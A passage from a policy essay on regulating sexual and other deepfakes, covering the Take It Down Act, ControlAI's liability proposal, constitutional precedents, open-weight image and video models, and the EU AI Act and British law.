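Congress chose a narrower approach in the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate imagery, including AI-generated images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this removal rule. The Act places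 no duty on developers of image models.

Before the Act passed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that people would use its removal rule against lawful material, including news and consensual pornography. The person making a request must sign it and state a good-faith belief that the image is non-consensual, but the Act has no appeal process for whoever posted it. The 48-hour deadline may also be too short to check a disputed claim. Platforms are protected from lawsuits if they remove a lawful image in good faith, but risk a penalty if they wrongly keep an image up. Trump added to the critics' concern when he told Congress that he planned to use the law because of how people treated him online.

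Enforcement can't show whether the critics were right, because the commission can act against platforms that fail to remove images, but the Act gives it no power to punish wrongful removals. Platforms do not have to publish the requests they receive or admit their mistakes, so the amount of lawful material they have removed since May 2026 is unknown.

### Identity checks and monitoring

Miotti and Wasil respond to objections about free speech, watermarks and existing law, but not about privacy. Yet their proposal would involve a lot of surveillance. It includes monitoring by model and compute providers, and they also suggest requiring users to register with verified accounts, much as bank customers do.

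These checks would apply to everyone who uses an image generator, most of whom have no interest in deepfakes. A log of their requests could reveal their politics, health or sexual interests, and linking it to a verified identity would make any leak much more damaging. Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, have made similar objections to online age checks. Monitoring by compute providers would be even more intrusive. A cloud company may not know what its customers are running, and Miotti and Wasil do not explain how it would detect deepfakes without inspecting customers' data.

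American law also protects anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), however, the Court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornographic websites. That decision helps ControlAI's case a little, because it shows that some identity checks are constitutional. But Texas was keeping children away from material that it could lawfully deny them, and most uses of an image generator are lawful for everyone.

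Despite these drawbacks, ControlAI's proposal could help identify offenders. The girls in the New Jersey case might have learned from a provider's records who had made the images of them. The police learned of Anderegg because Meta, which owns Instagram, reported the images he had allegedly sent. Federal law requires platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but does not require them to search for it. The proposal would add a duty to search, although this would not have exposed anything Anderegg did only on his own laptop.

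The traceability that Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues propose would be less intrusive because it covers only sexual images. A provider would still have to keep records but would not need to identify someone who only wanted a picture of a landscape.

### ControlAI's constitutional reply

Miotti and Wasil argue that a deepfake law could be consistent with the First Amendment because copyright and defamation laws already are. Both restrict speech but make exceptions. Copyright law allows "fair use" for purposes such as research, journalism and parody. For defamation, they cite the Supreme Court decisions in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). They propose similar exceptions for innocuous manipulation and point to the NO AI FRAUD Act, a bill that would have courts weigh the public's interest in a work against a person's rights in their likeness.

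The precedents do show that speech can be regulated, but the publisher won in both defamation cases. *Sullivan* made it harder for public officials to win by requiring them to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, so carelessness is not enough. If courts applied the same standard to deepfakes of politicians, ControlAI's negligence test would not meet it.

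*Falwell* is more helpful to ControlAI. *Hustler* had published a fake advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described drunken incest with his mother, and the Court protected it partly because no reasonable reader would have believed it. A deepfake, by definition, is something a reasonable person would believe. The decision therefore leaves room to punish a convincing fake of a public figure if the person responsible knew it conveyed a falsehood or was reckless about whether it did.

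The comparison with copyright is weaker. A copyright owner has rights in a particular work, and courts decide whether a use is fair by examining it in context, usually after publication. A developer's safeguard has to allow or block a request before the image exists, often without information about what the user intends to do with it.

Together, these precedents support narrow rules, such as a ban on sexual deepfakes of real people or penalties for fakes that defame or defraud someone, but not a general ban with a list of exceptions. Such a ban would reverse the approach of American law, which protects speech unless it falls into a recognised exception and requires the government to justify any further restriction.

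### Outside the United States

The constitutional objection is much weaker in Europe. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary in a democratic society, for example to protect other people's rights. Britain banned realistic computer-generated sexual images of children in the 1990s. In 2009 it also banned possessing obscene drawings and other non-photographic sexual images of children, so much of the letter's first demand was already British law.

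The practical objections apply in any country. A British company would have the same incentive to over-block as an American one, and a leaked log of requests would be just as damaging in Britain. Camrose's objection that the Lords amendments would endanger freedom of expression did not depend on the First Amendment.

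## Open-weight models and whether a ban can work

A ban on deepfakes may be impossible to enforce even where the law permits it. Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital rights organisation Access Now, raised this problem within days of the coalition's call for a ban. He was responding to that call, not to Critch's letter or Miotti and Wasil's paper. Heikkilä (2024) reported Leufer's view in *Bans on deepfakes take us only so far*, a newsletter for *MIT Technology Review*. He thought an outright ban might not be technically feasible because there is no button that turns deepfakes off. Heikkilä added that many harmful fakes come from open-source systems, which people can run on their own machines.

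Leufer only partly opposed the campaign. He wanted regulation to cover every actor in the pipeline, which is close to the campaign's idea. Heikkilä thought this might have to include Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers share models and code for download. She expected such rules to slow the spread of deepfakes, whereas the campaign promised to stop them.

### Why liability conflicts with open release

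Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor, patch or withdraw the copies people already have. Users can train their copies further on images of their choice and share the results. A filter supplied with the model works only as long as the user keeps it.

The open letter's test is whether safeguards are "too easily circumvented". A skilled user can get around most safeguards on an open-weight model, so a strict court might treat releasing the model as the fault. The letter would then amount to a ban on publishing any model good enough to make a convincing fake. A more lenient court would ask how much effort it took to get around the safeguards, and a developer that had kept the ability to make deepfakes out of the model during training might pass.

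Miotti and Wasil lean towards the strict outcome, since they expect malicious users to reach deepfake technology only through hosted services. But they never call publishing weights negligent in itself, and they list Stability AI, which publishes its weights, among the developers who would have to take reasonable steps. They do not discuss open release in their replies to objections, although their proposal would have changed that part of the industry most.

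### The harm that open release adds

In early 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues published the best-known defence of open models, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that open release spreads power more widely and lets outsiders study how models work. To judge its dangers, they proposed measuring marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or older software, while taking into account existing defences and how easily society could adapt. For many kinds of misuse, they found too little research to estimate the marginal risk.

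That July, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology policy, similarly recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. Both works were about open models in general, and neither was a reply to the campaign.

The evidence of marginal risk is fairly good for sexual deepfakes. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper et al., 2025) traces that risk to 2022. Before then, making a convincing fake usually took skill with photo-editing software, and image generators produced crude results. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as a hosted service, with filtered training data, blocked prompts and registered accounts. Researchers got some sexual content out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make sexual deepfakes of individuals at scale.

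Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The model's training data included pornography, and users could easily disable its filter for explicit images. Within months, online communities were using it to make sexual images of real people, and others had built tools that made this easy for beginners. People would have made some of these images with an older method, but not nearly as many.

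*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. They had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. The download count doesn't measure how many images people made, and some users may have wanted only harmless pictures of celebrities. Still, the variants were adapted to depict particular people, so the numbers are hard to explain by general interest in image generation.

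Marginal risk also gives critics of a ban their best argument today. The first capable image model added a lot of harm, but another of the same quality adds much less because the first is still available. This argument is weaker for video because good open-weight video models are recent, so safeguards on the next few releases could still make a large difference.

### What developers can change

Kamachee and colleagues counted how often ten popular families of open-weight video models appeared in searches of Reddit forums, Civitai and an archive of Civitai's models, and compared sexual material with everything else. On Reddit, two families accounted for 86% of the hits in sexual forums but 40% in ordinary ones. On Civitai, one family accounted for 94% of the sexual videos.

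The Civitai figure mainly reflects the family's overall dominance on the site, since the same family also accounted for 91% of the ordinary videos. The study also uses all sexual material as a proxy for abuse, whether or not it shows a real person. Still, it supports the campaign's view that the supply chain depends on a few sources at the top.

The best evidence that a developer's choices matter comes from three generations of Stability AI's image models. The company filtered adult images out of the training data for the second generation, then apparently stopped after users complained. Kamachee and colleagues counted the results on Civitai. The last column below is calculated from the ratios they report.

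| Model | Adult images filtered from training data | Hits for sexual images | Derived models tagged as sexual | Other derived models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, August 2022 | No | At least 179,345 | 37,075 | About 76,000 |
| Second generation, November 2022 | Yes | 128 | 186 | About 900 |
| Successor, July 2023 | Apparently not | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | About 28,000 |

Sexual use of the second generation almost disappeared, but so did most other use. It had about 200 times fewer sexual variants than the first generation and about 80 times fewer other variants. Filtering may have caused much of the wider decline, since some users said they had abandoned the model because it could not make sexual images. Others complained that it was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. People who disliked it could return to the first generation or wait for the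 successor, so one company's filter made its own model much less useful for abuse without necessarily reducing the total amount of abuse.

Filtering training data does not always work either. The developer of one of the video models most used for sexual material reported filtering all its training data but published almost no details. Someone with time and some skill can also train even a well-filtered model further to make sexual images.

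Developers can also try to suppress the ability after training. Most methods for doing this are easy to undo, but researchers are making them more durable. In one 2025 experiment, the suppression withstood up to 2,500 steps of further training on sexual images, and the model could still learn from harmless ones.

None of the ten video developers reported using this kind of safeguard or testing whether further training would restore a blocked ability. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten and got one brief reply. So hardly any developers of open-weight video models have published the proof of robustness that Miotti and Wasil wanted from them.

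Kamachee and colleagues do not want to ban open-weight models. They accept that these models help research and spread power, that powerful ones are probably inevitable, and that no safeguard is perfect. They also warn that gradual release, in which developers test a hosted version before publishing the weights, may burden academics and small developers more than large companies. Stella Biderman of the open-model research group EleutherAI co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 paper on marginal risk, so the two positions are closer than they appear in the argument over a ban.

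Supporters of a ban respond to the claim that it is too late by arguing that obstacles help even when some people get past them. They compare deepfakes with online piracy, where one study found that removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. The comparison is loose, because a would-be pirate can buy the film instead, and a single deepfake is enough to hurt the person it shows. But many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill, whom an extra obstacle is most likely to stop.

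Hosting a model is no guarantee either, as Grok showed.

### The sites that distribute models

A site that distributes models cannot monitor how people use them on their own computers, but it can refuse to host models made for abuse. In May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models designed to recreate real people. The news site 404 Media called this a major blow to the makers of non-consensual pornography. Users then saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules prohibited such material, but some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests, according to the reporting that Kamachee and colleagues cite.

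Moderating models is harder than moderating pictures. Gorwa and Veale (2023) point out that a model can contain objectionable content and also be an open-ended tool. A moderator can judge a picture by looking at it, but may not be able to tell from a model's file what people will make with it. Names and descriptions help only when uploaders are candid. In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms often associated with abusive models and found more than 29,000 results, though a model that matches such a term is not necessarily abusive.

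Defenders of open source argue that a repository is not a nudification service. As The Next Web summarises their case, Hugging Face neither builds these tools nor sells them for this purpose, and blaming it for its users' behaviour would mean blaming GitHub and every cloud company too. ControlAI wanted cloud companies to have duties, so it would not have found that absurd. The defence is persuasive for a general-purpose model that someone later misuses, but much weaker for a model advertised as producing a real woman's likeness that stays up for months after a complaint. A duty to act on such complaints would not affect ordinary open models.

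### Watermarks

Miotti and Wasil already doubted that watermarks could survive a determined user. Open-weight models make the problem worse, because users can alter the software that adds the mark. Heikkilä reported Leufer's further objection that if the large companies mark their output and others do not, people may assume that an unmarked picture is genuine. Compulsory watermarks could then make the most harmful fakes more believable.

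The European Union has made marking compulsory anyway. Since August 2026, companies offering new generative AI systems there have had to mark their output in a form that software can detect. Since 2 December, the rule has also covered systems already on the market (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The marks have to be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", so the rule does not depend on solving the problem that Miotti and Wasil described. It may help platforms label ordinary AI images, but it will do little to stop people from hiding where an image came from.

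The open letter suggested adding seals to genuine photographs, which would avoid part of this difficulty because the seals need no cooperation from people who make fakes. But until most cameras add them, a missing seal would be only weak evidence that a photograph is fake.

### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act now contains the rule closest to what the campaign demanded of developers. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit depictions of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act did not include this ban. Comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026) show that Spain suggested it. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added it to its negotiating position in March 2026, according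 to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

A company may not offer a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. It also may not offer a general-purpose system if three conditions hold:

- the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of using the system;
- users can produce it without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

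People and organisations that use an AI system break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making the forbidden material.

The article does not define "reasonable and adequate", which leaves companies unsure how much they have to do. The explanatory recitals in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrow the phrase somewhat. Measures should be reasonable for the particular system, and they count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Examples include cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Regulators and courts must still decide what "sufficiently" means, but the recitals make clear that a safeguard does not have to be perfect, a point on which Miotti and Wasil were inconsistent.

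The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower, so a small firm that makes only nudification software could face a low maximum.

In other ways the ban is much narrower than the campaign wanted. It doesn't cover political deepfakes or fraud, or require cloud companies to monitor their customers. It also excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed adults if no intimate parts are visible. Many of the images that made Grok notorious showed women in bikinis, which the ban generally wouldn't cover.

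### Does the ban cover open-weight models?

The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its rules, but not those that fall under its list of prohibited practices, as the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* shows. A nudification app would therefore be illegal even if its makers published its code under an open-source licence.

It is less clear whether the ban covers a developer that publishes only a model's weights. The ban applies to AI "systems", and the Act treats a model as one component that needs others, such as a user interface, to become a system. A developer might argue that it had released only a component, and that whoever built an app around it was responsible.

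The phrase "significant technical modification" makes the EU's rule more lenient toward open developers than the letter's test would be. A developer has a good argument that it complied if abuse requires retraining a carefully filtered model, but that argument looks weak if a user only has to turn off a filter. The recitals also say that corrections after reported misuse should be reasonable given how the company released the system, and they mention open-source releases. A developer could publish a safer version and stop distributing the old one, but nobody could expect it to recall existing copies. Read this way, the EU's rule discourages careless open releases without banning open release.

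Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the ban to cover misuse of open-weight models more clearly. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, linked to deepfake pornography. The 50 include members whose biographies merely appeared beside a link to a nudification tool. The searches found manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women. The researchers write that much of the harm is on small sites, often based offshore, where a European fine may be hard to collect.

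For that reason they also want duties for app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain name registrars, which are easier to find than the people who make deepfakes. On the day the EU's ban took effect, the European Commission asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission also published draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

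Arkansas went further than the EU in one respect with an April 2025 law that lets the state's attorney general sue the developer or provider of an image generator used to make a deepfake, if the generator lacked "reasonable safeguards". This standard is close to ControlAI's negligence test, and Kamachee and colleagues cite the law as an example of one aimed at models themselves.

### Britain

British law has concentrated on users and on tools built for abuse. Since February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. The *Crime and Policing Bill*, which the government introduced in February 2025, included an offence of making, possessing or supplying AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. Ministers later promised to ban nudification tools as well, and The Next Web reported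 that they planned to do so at the end of 2026. This approach keeps to the distinction Camrose drew in 2024 between ordinary AI software and "purpose-built criminal tools". An open-weight model with many lawful uses would be difficult to classify as purpose-built for crime, however poor its safeguards.

Britain has a form of liability that could reach further. If people acting on a company's behalf commit bribery, the company can be guilty of failing to prevent it. The same is true of fraud if the company is large. A company can defend itself by proving that it had proper procedures. Shultz and colleagues recommend that the EU adopt "failure to prevent" liability for companies in the deepfake supply chain. As in ControlAI's proposal, the company would have to show that it had taken precautions.
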